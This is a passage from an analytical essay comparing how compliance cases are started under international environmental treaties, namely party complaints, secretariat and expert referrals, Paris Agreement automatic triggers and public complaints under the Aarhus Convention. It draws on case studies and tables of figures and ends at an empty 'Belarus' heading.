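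But the committee already knew about the dam when Montenegro complained. Four non-governmental organisations, two from each country, had written to it in May 2020, and it had asked both governments for clarification. When Montenegro's complaint arrived, the committee moved the information it had gathered into the new case. The complaint therefore gave the committee a formal case, with a hearing and a claimant who kept checking the other government's answers, but it did not uncover a hidden breach.

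### Belarus and the barrier in the Białowieża Forest

Belarus, which had itself been the subject of an Espoo complaint, made the ninth one in April 2023. It complained that Poland was building a barrier through the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site that crosses their border, without following the convention. Poland answered that the convention did not cover security walls and that, even if it did, Article 2(8) allowed national security laws to take precedence.

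Belarus rejected the security argument and stressed the damage to the forest's ecosystem. The committee then asked Poland to explain its security reasons in detail and to define "deforestation" and "large area", since the convention's list of covered projects includes deforestation of large areas. It asked Belarus how it defined the same terms and whether it had ever requested consultations with Poland.

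By June 2026 the committee had issued findings on Poland, and the EU and its members had defended the country. In a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), they fully supported Poland's "East Shield" border project and stressed that Article 2(8) covers projects of this kind. Their emphasis on this point suggests that the findings were not entirely in Poland's favour. The parties, many of which are EU members, are due to consider draft decisions on compliance in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026.

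A critic of party complaints could say that Belarus, in complaining about trees, was using an environmental treaty in a wider quarrel, since EU members regard the border as a place where they face military and hybrid threats. A defender can answer that Belarus's motives do not settle whether Poland had to consult it. The committee dealt with the risk of such misuse in an ordinary way, by asking each side for evidence on the legal points.

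The barrier also shows how much a second route can matter. Several stakeholders had already complained about it under the Bern Convention, Europe's treaty on wildlife and natural habitats. According to the Council of Europe's *Fence Construction on the Polish-Belarusian Border*, the convention's Bureau, its steering group, dismissed the complaint in autumn 2022 because it was satisfied with the Polish government's response. About half a year later Belarus raised the barrier under Espoo, whose committee examined it. The two treaties impose different duties, so the Espoo committee was not correcting the Bureau, but without a party's complaint the question of consultation might never have come up.

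### South Africa's complaint under Kyoto

South Africa's 2006 complaint is the only one of the twelve that did not arise from a project in a neighbouring country. South Africa wrote on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of more than a hundred developing countries that it then chaired. It complained that several industrialised countries had not submitted reports on their progress under the Kyoto Protocol six months after the deadline. No member of the bloc claimed particular harm from a missing report. The complaint relied on the shared interest of all parties in knowing whether the industrialised countries were keeping their promises.

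South Africa's complaint went to the facilitative branch of the Kyoto committee, which advises and assists parties, while the enforcement branch deals with missed emissions targets. The facilitative branch dismissed it on procedural grounds, according to the 2024 study. The rules did not make clear whether one party could complain on behalf of a group, or about several parties at once. South Africa had also not named the countries it was complaining about, attached corroborating information or shown which specific commitment each country had broken.

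The last of these objections is easier to understand because the complaint cited Article 3.1 of the Protocol, which limits emissions and does not deal with reports.

According to the study, the dismissal was too literal. South Africa had defined the group by its overdue reports and sent the complaint to all fifteen countries, so none of them could have had much doubt that it was about them. That is a fair criticism of the first objection. The demand for supporting information is easier to defend, since Kyoto's rules expressly require it and a government should not have to work out the case against itself. But a list of the fifteen countries and the dates their reports were due would have met most of the branch's objections. The record contains no second attempt by South Africa or any other member of the bloc.

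The branch closed the matter for Latvia and Slovenia because both had met their obligations in the meantime. It is unknown whether the complaint made them comply sooner, because a report that is six months late may arrive without outside pressure. The other thirteen countries never had to answer the substance of the complaint.

The only complaint that relied solely on a duty owed to all parties failed before the committee considered that duty. The branch did not reject the idea that any party may defend a common interest, and no later complaint has tested it.

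### What the complaints have in common

Eleven of the twelve complaints arose under two regional treaties from the same UN commission, and each of the eleven was made by a neighbouring state. They concerned specific, large projects, among them power plants, mines, oil and gas works, waterways and a border barrier. The complaining state usually claimed that the other government had failed to assess, notify, consult or inform. None of the eleven concerned a quantity, such as a tonnage of gas or a number of shipments over an agreed limit.

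The complaining governments put some effort into their cases. Romania and Lithuania each used two treaties against one project, and Montenegro complained about two neighbours in fifteen months. The Espoo cases lasted for years, and the complaining state kept supplying comments and evidence after its first letter. The committees reached findings, some of them firm, but Belarus finished its nuclear plant during the case and Bosnia and Herzegovina has not given up its dam.

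## The case for secretariats, experts and committees starting cases

A treaty that limits quantities needs someone to compare each country's figures with its limit every year. Governments have not done this by filing complaints against each other, and a government that is over its limit may prefer to wait and see whether anyone notices. Most compliance procedures therefore give the task to the treaty's secretariat, teams of outside experts or the committee itself.

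The main argument for letting secretariats, experts and committees start cases is that no state has to accuse another. A complaint from a neighbour adds to the two countries' other disputes. A secretariat writes because a report is late or a figure is over the limit, so a government can answer its letter as a technical matter. The government can also expect that other countries in the same position have received the same letter. Checking every party also removes the element of luck in party complaints, where a country's chance of facing a case depends partly on who its neighbours are.

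Officials are also in a good position to notice a breach. The secretariat receives every party's reports, while no single government has much reason to read all the others'. The secretariat can also write to a ministry that has too few staff to notice its own problem or to write a submission about it.

### Checking the yearly figures

Under the Montreal Protocol, every party reports each year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The secretariat then calculates

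consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol's secretariat weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer and compares the total with the country's limit. A developing country that consumed an average of 200 tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997, its baseline period, was allowed half that, or 100 tonnes, in 2005. If it produced none, imported 120 tonnes and exported 5, it consumed 115 tonnes, 15 over its limit. The secretariat can see this without knowing the government's motives. It then asks for an explanation, which may settle the matter if an official entered a wrong number.

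Most of the Montreal cases are based on reported data. In 1998 the parties adopted nine decisions on individual countries, all in the former Soviet bloc, including Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan. In these decisions the parties typically cited the consumption the country had reported and stated that the country was in breach. In 2002 they adopted more than a dozen, most of them on developing countries, whose first limit on CFCs had taken effect in July 1999. The decisions usually do not record who first raised the matter, so they only roughly indicate how many cases the secretariat referred.

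The method can work even with governments that would be unlikely to accept an accusation. In 2014 the parties found North Korea in breach of its limits on HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, based on North Korea's own report for 2013.

The air-pollution convention's secretariat makes the same kind of comparison with reported emissions. A 1988 protocol under that convention required parties to bring their nitrogen oxide emissions back to the 1987 level by the end of 1994. In the early 2000s the secretariat referred Greece, Ireland and Spain to the committee for exceeding that level. These were fairly wealthy countries with no prospect of aid, and unlike Norway they had not come forward. Spain's case stayed open for most of the following decade, so referral by officials did not bring a quick result either.

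This method's weakness is that the secretariat can only compare the figures it receives. By 2010 the Montreal parties had agreed to end almost all production of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, and governments reported almost none. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a US government atmospheric chemist, and his colleagues reported that emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than just before. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

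The secretariat had no excessive figure to query because the producers were making the chemical illegally and did not report it. Scientists found the problem by measuring the air. The parties discussed it at their meetings, the Chinese authorities tightened their inspections, and emissions fell, but the parties adopted no finding of breach against China. Unlike the staff of some arms control treaties, the ozone secretariat has no inspectors who can look for undeclared activity.

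### Basel's nine referrals

The Basel committee had received no cases by 2008, which it blamed only partly on its lack of money. It told the parties that year that it could not open a case even when it learned of a difficulty, and that members of the public could not bring one. The secretariat could refer a country only for failing to submit its yearly report, so it could not refer one for breaching the convention's requirements on waste crossing a border. The committee also thought that governments did not understand that its purpose was to help them.

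The parties told the committee to deal with the lack of cases. It studied two reports on the subject and recommended three changes: a power to open cases itself, a wider power for the secretariat, and permission to spend the implementation fund on countries the secretariat had referred. The secretariat sent the committee nine cases before the parties had acted on any of these recommendations.

The timing casts doubt on the committee's diagnosis. The nine referrals came under the old rule, before the parties widened the secretariat's power at their 2011 meeting. Missing reports were common, and the secretariat could have used the old rule against the countries responsible at any time since 2002. The difference by 2009 was that the parties had asked for cases.

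Critics of secretariat referral expect staff to hesitate before reporting the governments they depend on. Basel's first six years fit that criticism, but the next three suggest that staff refer countries more readily once the governing body makes clear that it wants them to. The nine countries were also easier to refer than a large exporter of waste would have been, since they were accused only of not submitting a report.

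The 2011 reform had some effect. The old rule covered only reports, so the cases about countries' failure to name national authorities, which the Basel Convention lists as resolved, must have followed the change. The reform extended the route to a second administrative duty but led to no listed case about a shipment.

In 2011 the parties asked the committee to evaluate the wider power in time for their 2013 meeting. They repeated the request at that meeting and again in 2015, when they set a deadline of 2019. The convention's account records these requests but no conclusion, so it is unclear whether the parties thought the wider power was a success.

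The committee has meanwhile turned to checking all parties at once. For its 2026 meeting, the Basel Convention (2026) gives draft classifications of how well parties reported for 2022 and 2023. Another paper lists the parties that have not said whether they have a national law to carry out the convention. Checking every party treats countries equally, and a poor grade may embarrass a government into filing. But a grade does not bring an action plan and the money to carry it out, as a case can.

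### Kyoto's expert review teams

Each year under the Kyoto Protocol, a team of experts reviewed every industrialised country's emissions inventory, its official estimate of the greenhouse gases it had released. The experts were neither the country's rivals nor the treaty's permanent staff. Governments nominated them, but nobody reviewed their own country.

A team that found a problem first raised it with the government, which had a chance to correct it. If the problem remained and concerned a binding requirement, the team wrote it into its report as a "question of implementation". The secretariat then had to forward the question to the compliance committee, and no government could stop it. The committee's enforcement branch handled most questions on a timetable measured in weeks. The country could reply in writing and ask for a hearing. A country that failed the tests for emissions trading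 lost the right to trade its allowances until it fixed the problem.

Between 2008 and 2012 the enforcement branch dealt with questions about eight countries.

| Country | What the experts questioned | Decision | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system for estimating emissions | Breach, April 2008 | Trading rights restored, November 2008 |
| Canada | Electronic registry of allowances | No further action, June 2008 | Closed |
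| Croatia | Calculation of its allowed emissions | Breach, November 2009 | Trading rights restored, February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | National system | Breach, June 2010 | Trading rights restored, February 2011 |
| Romania | National system | Breach, August 2011 | Trading rights restored, July 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system | Breach, October 2011 | Trading rights restored, March 2012 |
| Lithuania | National system | Breach, December 2011 | Trading rights restored, October 2012 |
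| Slovakia | National system | Breach, August 2012 | Resolved, July 2013 |

A few more questions followed in later years. The branch found a breach in seven of the eight cases, and six of those seven countries fixed the problem within a year. Espoo complaints, by comparison, have run for a decade or more. The countries probably acted quickly in part because several had spare allowances, which they could sell only while they had trading rights. Another reason was that a ministry could fix the problem itself. Greece, for instance, had moved the work of compiling its inventory from one institution to another, and had to show the branch that the new arrangement worked.

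Croatia's case took longer because it involved a dispute about the law. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to the baseline for its allowance under the Protocol, citing a decision by the parties to the older UN climate convention that allowed the addition. The branch held that the Protocol's own rules did not allow it. Croatia appealed to the Protocol's governing body, but withdrew the appeal in 2011 and accepted the lower figure. No other government had to argue that Croatia was claiming too much, although every other party had an interest in the outcome.

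All eight questions concerned systems for counting emissions, not whether a country had emitted too much. Under the Protocol, nobody could judge whether a country had met its target until the five-year period had ended and the experts had reviewed the final figures. Canada's emissions were far above its target throughout, as its reports showed every year. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the Protocol, and it left a year later, before the final review. The experts had not missed anything, but the rules let a country leave before anyone could judge whether it had met its target.

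### Espoo: cases the committee chooses

The Espoo committee can open a case when it becomes aware of a possible breach, usually from a letter. Under its operating rules, the source must not be anonymous, the project must be a type the convention covers, the information must support a "profound suspicion" of a breach, and the committee must have time for the case. It normally begins by asking the governments concerned for information, and many matters end there. The committee had begun an inquiry of this kind into the Buk Bijela dam before Montenegro's complaint superseded it.

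The committee had opened five cases by 2014 and has opened more since. The fourth and fifth both concerned nuclear power stations, and no government had complained to the committee about either.

Without consulting its neighbours, Ukraine had licensed two ageing reactors at Rivne to run for another twenty years. The committee concluded that the extension needed an environmental assessment, as a new project would, and the parties endorsed this in 2014. The question mattered to every country with old reactors, which may be why no government had been eager to raise it. In 2020 the parties adopted guidance on when extending a reactor's life requires consultation.

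The other case was about Hinkley Point C, a new British power station. The United Kingdom had decided that serious harm to other countries was so unlikely that it did not need to notify them. In 2016 the committee found that it should have notified them. The parties could not agree on the committee's draft decisions about individual countries at their 2017 meeting in Minsk, and they adopted decisions only at an extra session in February 2019.

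A committee that chooses its cases is less fair than a uniform check. Britain could reasonably ask why the committee had picked its reactor and not one of the many others in Europe. "Profound suspicion" is a matter of judgment, and the cases the committee hears about depend on which groups write to it. But it can take up breaches that never appear in a table of figures, such as a decision not to consult anyone. The Montreal and Basel secretariats could not have found the Rivne case by reading annual reports.

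### Paris: a missed deadline opens a case

The Paris Agreement goes furthest in removing choice about whether to start a case. Before each meeting of the compliance committee, the secretariat provides a list of what every party has filed. The committee must take up a case when a party has no current climate plan, has not filed a required report, or has missed the sessions at which countries question one another about their progress. For developed countries, the required reports include one every two years on the climate finance they expect to provide.

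When a document is late, the Paris committee notifies the government, asks what is causing the delay, offers a consultation and closes the case once the document arrives. It cannot extend a deadline. C2ES, an American climate-policy institute, contrasts this approach with Kyoto's because the Paris committee imposes no penalties.

The first reports under the agreement's transparency rules were due at the end of 2024, and new plans were due on 10 February 2025. The table shows the position at the end of each meeting since then. The last row comes from UA.News, and the other figures come from PAICC's 2025 annual report, UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and PAICC's July 2026 report.

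| Position at | Parties without a new plan | Plans filed since the previous row | Parties with mandatory reports missing | Parties that had not answered the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | n/a | 37 | n/a |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 8 | 33 | n/a |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 33 | 28 | More than 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 75 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Annual report, after the September 2026 meeting | About 30 | About 15 | Not given | 3 |

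The agreement had 195 parties when the committee opened these cases and 194 after the United States left. In a separate count that fits the trend, an AFP article in The Straits Times, *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026), reports that the UN had received plans from 154 countries by August 2026, which would leave 40 without one.

The rule reached almost every party. No party would have filed 171 complaints, and a secretariat with discretion might well have started with a few small countries. At the same meeting, the committee opened cases on large and small emitters for the same reason. India, Algeria, Cameroon and Guyana filed plans between March and July 2026, according to *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026), a report in the Swedish environmental magazine *Miljö & Utveckling*. Oman followed soon after.

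The parties themselves limited this equality by letting the least developed countries and small island states submit their reports when they see fit. The committee therefore applies the reporting deadline only to the other 119 parties, though 28 of the exempt countries had reported by July 2026.

### How much credit the committee deserves

By July 2026, 126 of the 171 parties had filed their plans and 23 of the 37 had sent their missing reports. Some of these countries may have filed without the committee's prompting. At the March 2026 meeting, Christine Adam, who heads the secretariat's legal division, credited the committee with "driving the resolution of 50 considerations of issues", the committee's term for cases. But 50 is the total number of cases that had closed by 2 October 2025, 41 over plans and 9 over reports, so her figure includes any country that would have filed anyway.

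The pace of filing is a rough test of whether opening cases prompts parties to file. Six parties filed late plans in the eight weeks between the deadline and the April 2025 meeting, before the committee had opened any cases. After it opened them, the pace fell, with eight parties filing in fifteen weeks. The pace rose to about three plans a week from mid-July 2025 to March 2026, then dropped below one a week again.

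The busy period coincided with a United Nations climate summit in New York in September and the annual climate conference in Belém in November, when leaders wanted something to announce. The committee had also asked for replies by 22 September, so its letters may have added to the pressure, but the dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of the letters from that of the meetings.

One document also accounts for much of the largest jump. The EU and its 27 member states submit a single joint plan but count as 28 parties. They agreed on their plan in early November 2025, days before Belém, after a long argument about the EU's target for 2040. When it arrived, 28 cases closed at once. Another 47 parties filed between October and March, fewer than two a week. The committee's letter probably did little to settle the EU's argument.

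The committee can more plausibly take credit for the fall in the number of silent governments. In March 2026, 28 parties had sent it no information despite several reminders. It wrote to each of them individually, asked for an answer or a consultation, and discussed naming those that stayed silent. By July, 12 were still silent. The committee invited them to a consultation in September, and by the time of the annual report only the three that it named were still silent.

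The committee's letters, and perhaps the prospect of being named, are the most likely reason these governments answered, since nobody else was asking them to. Some may have left the list by filing a document instead. Either way, the committee now knows what is holding most of them back. In Sudan, according to Miljö & Utveckling, the civil war had stopped work on the plan.

In response to those explanations, the committee also had the secretariat prepare a guide to the money and expertise available for writing plans and reports. The committee now sends the guide to governments with overdue documents. One of the four countries that held consultations in autumn 2025 had filed its plan by March 2026. Another government asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend.

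### Where judgment comes back in

An automatic trigger is a good answer to the worry that staff depend on money from the states they report. The Paris committee has repeatedly asked for secure funding for the secretariat's legal division, which serves it. The EU, Japan and Switzerland have made voluntary contributions in recent years, as Norway did earlier. The EU also had an open case in 2025. Its support for the division could not have prevented the case, because staff only record what has arrived and the case then follows automatically under the rule.

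But someone still has to decide what counts as a breach. In 2025 the committee's members disagreed about whether a new plan must run to a later date than the last one to count as its successor, or could improve on it in another way. They agreed that a party has a current plan only if the plan covers the time of the committee's meeting. In March 2026 the committee found that one party failed this test and opened a case, which it closed in July after the party filed a new plan. The committee had also discovered that the secretariat's public registry could label a plan as out of date while the country was still carrying it out. If the members had relied on the label alone, they could have opened a case against a country that had done nothing wrong.

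The duty to report on future climate finance has been harder to apply. It falls on developed countries, but the committee's members disagree about which countries those are. Some would go by how a country describes itself in its own report, and others by a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. The committee opened no case about a finance report in 2025. The trigger is automatic on paper, but it can only operate once the parties have settled which countries have to report.

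The committee can also choose whether to name countries, and its members were divided about doing so in March and again in July. The three states they finally named had filed neither a plan nor a report and had never replied. Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina are larger emitters, among the world's top 40, and also had no new plan, but the committee did not name them, which spared them the public embarrassment. A government can therefore avoid being named without submitting a plan, as long as it answers the committee's letters. That follows from the committee's purpose, which is to get governments talking.

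The fact that 171 of 195 parties missed the deadline is a reason to ask whether the rule was at fault, since problems particular to individual governments don't adequately explain lateness on that scale. The committee may refer problems that many parties share to the governing body, and some members said that the parties should set an explicit date for the next round of plans. By July 2026 the committee was still working on criteria for such problems. It has, however, publicised the next deadlines, which are 31 December 2026 for the second set of reports and 11 February 2030 for the next plans.

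### Late paperwork and weak promises

The objection that automatic triggers catch only late paperwork is true of the Paris Agreement, because its committee may not judge a plan's content. A UN analysis described in The Straits Times found that the 154 plans would cut global emissions by about 6 per cent by 2035. Scientists say a cut of roughly 60 per cent from 2019 levels is needed to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. If every remaining party filed a plan, the committee would have no open cases about plans, but the planned cuts would still fall almost as far short.

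Defenders of the trigger can say that a weak plan is better than none, because other countries and the public can criticise it. Reports are more valuable still, since they let outsiders see whether emissions are falling. The parties also probably would not have accepted a committee with power to judge their targets, since many of them at first wanted only self-referral. These are good reasons to have the trigger, but a high filing rate does not measure how well countries are tackling climate change.

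Paris has a route through which the committee can examine the content of reports, and it resembles Kyoto's. Teams of technical experts review each country's report, and the committee reads their findings. If it sees "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, it may take the matter up, but only if the country agrees. Under Kyoto, the experts' question went to the committee whether or not the country agreed.

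The Paris committee has moved slowly on expert reports, and by July 2026 it had not started a case from one. It had 11 reports before it in October 2025, 28 in March 2026 and 43 in July. For the March meeting it distributed 24 of them at random among its members, who tried out a draft method for analysing them and concluded that they needed training and a shared set of criteria. The secretariat held a training session in June. In July the members were still discussing what makes an inconsistency significant or persistent, and volunteers agreed to work on the question.

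Part of the delay is unavoidable, because an error cannot be persistent until a country has repeated it, and the second round of reports is not due until the end of 2026. Even then, the committee will still need the country's consent. A government that has deliberately misreported its figures has much more reason to refuse than one that has made an honest mistake. The parties have asked the committee to review its own rules and recommend changes for their meeting in November 2027, where they could remove the consent requirement if enough of them wanted to.

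## The case for letting the public complain

A secretariat can only check what governments send it, and governments seldom report that they refused to release a file or held a public hearing only after taking the decision. The people affected know at once. Supporters of public complaints add that these people have a reason to act, because the planned road or incinerator will be near their homes. Unlike another state, a residents' group has no trade talks or border agreement to put at risk when it accuses a government.

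A Ukrainian group, Ecopravo-Lviv, complained to the Aarhus committee about the Bystroe canal in the Danube Delta on 5 May 2004, a month before Romania did, according to UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005). The committee examined the two complaints together and found Ukraine in breach on both. Five days after Ecopravo-Lviv's complaint, a Moldovan group called Biotica complained about Turkmenistan's new law on associations, and the committee found Turkmenistan in breach too. No government had complained about that law, and a group inside Turkmenistan would have taken a considerable risk by doing so.

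### What the Aarhus committee accepts

Under Decision I/7, which the parties adopted in 2002, any person or organisation may complain to the committee about any party, without being a citizen of the country or showing a personal interest. According to Grant's *Digest of Aarhus Committee Decisions*, the committee must consider the complaint unless it is anonymous, abuses the right to complain, is manifestly unreasonable, or is incompatible with the decision or the convention. Complainants must give the committee their names but can ask it to keep the names confidential if they fear reprisals against themselves or others. The committee sets a low bar for substance, but it rejected two of its first 11 complaints because they were too vague to connect with any article of the convention.

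The Aarhus committee's rule on domestic remedies is looser than that of the European Court of Human Rights, which normally requires applicants to exhaust the national courts first. The committee has to take into account any available domestic remedy, unless the remedy takes unreasonably long or plainly would not work. In its 2005 report it added that failing to use a good remedy does not by itself rule out a complaint. It did reject one early complaint as premature, because the matter had only just gone to a national court of appeal.

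Governments regularly contest whether complainants must first try the domestic courts. In 2026 a charity, the Lifescape Project, complained to the committee that the British public cannot properly challenge subsidy decisions, citing an award to the power company Drax. The charity had not gone to the tribunal that hears such challenges because it does not cap the costs a losing claimant may have to pay. The UK replied that the charity should have tried, according to *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, a blog post from Landmark Chambers, a group of London barristers, two of whom have represented the UK before the committee. A strict rule that complainants must go to domestic courts first would have required the charity to take the financial risk it was complaining about.

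A reluctant state can also delay public complaints by declaring, within a year of the convention taking effect for it, that it cannot accept them for up to four years. Because of that one-year window, the first complaints could arrive only from October 2003. No party had used the opt-out by March 2005, when the committee reported on its first two years.

A committee of nine independent experts decides the cases, and non-governmental organisations may nominate candidates for it, as The Lawyer's *UN creates watchdog to police environment regulations* reported in 2003. The government has five months to answer a complaint. The committee then normally holds a hearing, sends its draft findings to both sides for comment and adopts a final version, which goes to the treaty's governing body at its next four-yearly meeting. The committee describes the procedure as a way to improve compliance, not to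 redress individual wrongs, so a successful complainant receives no compensation.

### How many complaints, and how they end

| Route under the Aarhus Convention | Cases | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public complaint | At least 233 | Summer 2026 |
| Party complaint | 2 | July 2026 |
| Self-referral | Probably 1 | October 2024 |
| Secretariat referral | None recorded | October 2025 |
| Request from the governing body | 5 | October 2024 |
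| Referral by the Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders | 1 | October 2025 |

The first figure comes from the committee's own numbering, which had reached 233 in Landmark Chambers' post. In October 2024 the committee's vice-chair, Clément, counted 210 public complaints and three cases brought by parties (*Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*). *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) lists only two complaints by one party against another, Romania's and Lithuania's, so the third case was probably a party referring itself. UNECE (2007) recorded no secretariat referral, and UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the eighty-eighth meeting* (2025) lists none. The secretariat has had the right to refer cases since 2002, but with so many complaints it has had little need to.

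Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* reports that about 35 per cent of public complaints have proved inadmissible or been closed without findings. The rest have led to findings or are still waiting for them. Bechtel's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025) reports that the committee had adopted more than 90 findings on public complaints by March 2025 and had ten more ready that autumn. Slightly under half of all complaints had therefore reached a finding.

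The share that ended in a finding of breach is less certain, because findings include cases in which the committee cleared the government. In the first round, the committee found a breach in four of the five complaints it decided. Five cases are too few to project over two decades, but complainants have clearly won often. In November 2025 the committee was still following up decisions from the 2021 meeting about 18 parties, well over a third of the membership.

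These totals reflect where people can complain more than where breaches are worst. Schneider and Andrusevych, who leave out findings that add nothing new to the law, list 15 entries on the United Kingdom and none on Azerbaijan or Tajikistan. Of the 39 public complaints open in late 2025, seven concerned Ireland and none a country in Central Asia or the Caucasus. A public complaint needs someone who knows the convention, can write a legal argument and does not expect trouble from the police. Biotica's case shows that foreigners can sometimes step in, but they seldom have.

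Bechtel, a lawyer at the environmental law group ClientEarth, credits the findings with several changes in law. Environmental groups gained wider rights to challenge acts of EU institutions and German authorities, the Czech Republic improved public participation in environmental assessment, and the UK limited claimants' costs in environmental cases. ClientEarth uses the procedure itself, but anyone can check these legal changes.

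The committee can also keep up pressure for years. In 2017 the parties cautioned Bulgaria because its courts would not hear challenges to certain building plans and permits, but Bulgaria maintained that the convention did not require a change. The Council of the EU's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* reproduced the draft decision for November 2025, which kept the caution and provided for a second one from January 2028. The draft decision also endorsed a new finding that Bulgaria charged non-governmental organisations more than five times as much as sole traders for a final appeal.

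### The Special Rapporteur's referral

Article 3(8) of the convention forbids governments to penalise, persecute or harass people for using their rights under it. The committee takes years over a case, which is little help to someone facing arrest, so in 2021 the parties created a Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders, who can contact a government immediately. Michel Forst, a former UN rapporteur on human rights defenders, holds the post. He can also refer a government to the committee, which he first did in 2025 with the United Kingdom.

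This route falls between a public complaint and a referral by officials, because members of the public bring their cases to Forst and he chooses which to pass on. He has used it sparingly, although he was handling more than 100 complaints of harassment, threats and intimidation by July 2026, according to Martins's *Aarhus Convention*. The committee is still working out how to treat his referrals. In June 2026 the EU asked it to clarify the admissibility criteria and to keep a way to dismiss referrals that do not meet them (Council of the European Union, *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties*, 2026).

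### Public complaints under other treaties

Several other agreements let the public start a case. The figures for the last four rows are approximate.

| Agreement | What a complaint can lead to | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers, 2003 (under Aarhus) | Findings and recommendations | None by March 2020 |
| Protocol on Water and Health, 1999 (under the UNECE Water Convention) | Findings and recommendations | Almost none |
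| Bern Convention (European wildlife), 1979 | Visits to the site and recommendations to the government | Well over 100 since the 1980s |
| Escazú Agreement, 2018 | Findings and recommendations | Few; the parties first elected the committee in 2023 |
| North American environmental agreements, 1994 and 2020 | A published record of the facts, without a finding of breach | About 100 since 1995, of which about a quarter led to a record |

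The two protocols show that people may not complain even when they are allowed to. A person whose government withholds pollution data can already complain under the Aarhus Convention, whose committee is far better known.

The Bern system developed through practice and has no basis in the convention's text. Its steering group decides which complaints go further, so the governments in that group keep some control over what reaches the full meeting. Governments have tighter control in North America. Residents of Canada, Mexico and the United States can claim that one of the three is not enforcing its environmental law, but the secretariat may prepare a factual record only if at least two of the governments tell it to. Both systems have still attracted about 100 cases or more, on subjects such as wetlands and fisheries that go well beyond the public's procedural rights. These cases weaken the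 argument that public complaints suit only treaties like Aarhus.

Under other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, a letter from the public is only information. Under Kyoto, qualified organisations could send facts to the committee but not start a case. Of these treaties, Espoo gives letters the most weight, since its committee may open a case because of one, as it did over the reactors at Rivne. But the writer has no right to take part in the proceedings, whereas an Aarhus complainant can attend the hearing, comment on the draft findings and object if the government misstates the facts.

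### Backlog and lack of money

When the public can complain, a small committee receives more cases than it can handle. In November 2025 the oldest complaint still awaiting findings dated from 2014. The committee had two full-time staff in March 2025, and its members work unpaid. In *Ten years a chair*, a review of his time leading the committee, Ebbesson (2025) argues that it has improved compliance but has failed to provide the timely review that the convention requires of national courts.

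New complaints arrive at a modest rate of about one a month. The numbers assigned to them rose from 210 to 233 in a little under two years. If a third of these complaints drop out early, the committee has to produce eight or nine findings a year to keep its backlog from growing. It finished about 11 in 2025, a pace that could slowly have reduced the backlog, but it no longer has the staff to keep that up.

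EEB's *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), a letter from some forty environmental groups, reports that by June 2026 the secretariat was letting go the junior official who worked on compliance, which left the committee with part of one person's time. Contributions are voluntary, with an agreed minimum of 2,000 dollars a year, and 28 parties had not yet paid for 2026. Germany was about 357,000 dollars short and the UK about 292,000, measured against a scale the parties had declined to adopt. When the parties met in November 2025, the convention had only about 20,000 dollars in hand for 2026, and they accepted an EU proposal to keep contributions voluntary.

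Martins, writing for the same federation of environmental groups, calls the shortage a tactic by governments that dislike the committee's findings. That is hard to establish, because the UN as a whole is short of cash and the late payers include countries with few cases against them, such as Estonia and Latvia. She also argues that the backlog is a symptom of the breaches themselves, which is fair up to a point, although a third of complaints never reach a finding. Whatever the motive for paying late, governments can slow the committee down by not paying, and they don't have to defend that in public.

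Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* argues that the committee must be more selective about the cases it takes if the system is to function. The committee has discussed summary decisions on admissibility and has moved some of its meetings online. Faster rejection would save some time at the start of a case, but it would do little for the 13 complaints on which the committee was already deliberating in late 2025, because writing the findings is the slow part.

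### The finding on the UK's EU withdrawal bill

In October 2025 the committee adopted findings on a complaint from 2017 about the bill that prepared British law for leaving the EU. It concluded that the UK had breached the convention by lacking proper arrangements for consulting the public while ministers prepare legislation. The convention does not cover bodies acting as legislators, so the case depended on whether ministers drafting a bill fall under that exception. The finding affected how a government drafts any law with a significant effect on the environment.

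The governing body met in Geneva a few weeks later. According to Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, the UK first proposed postponing the findings on every country until the next regular meeting, four years away. It also refused to endorse findings on a long-running complaint about the high cost of going to court. The EU's draft position would have postponed any findings that the parties had received less than nine or twelve months before the meeting, which affected decisions on eight countries, six of them EU members.

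The EU argued that governments had too little time to study the late findings, given their volume and complexity. The committee's members replied that they had met every deadline and the same timetable had applied at the previous six meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a member and former advocate general at the EU's highest court, told the parties that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal scholars who sharply criticise both the EU and the UK, report that the EU then changed its position and the UK did not. The UK said that endorsing the findings would amount to constitutional upheaval.

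The parties agreed by consensus to postpone only the decision on the UK and to review how the compliance procedure works, according to the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). The EU's complaint about timing is reasonable for future meetings, because a government sees draft findings about itself in advance but has only weeks to study those about others. But the complaint was a poor reason to change the timetable after the committee had followed it.

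Postponement had a practical effect because a finding counts in interpreting the convention once the governing body endorses it, and national courts may then take notice of it. In April 2026 the committee asked the UK for a plan of action, and the UK refused because the parties had not endorsed the draft decision. That June the EU supported the UK's suggestion that the review might lead to changes in existing decisions, including Decision I/7, which gives the public its right to complain. The EU added that this did not prejudge the outcome.

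### Belarus

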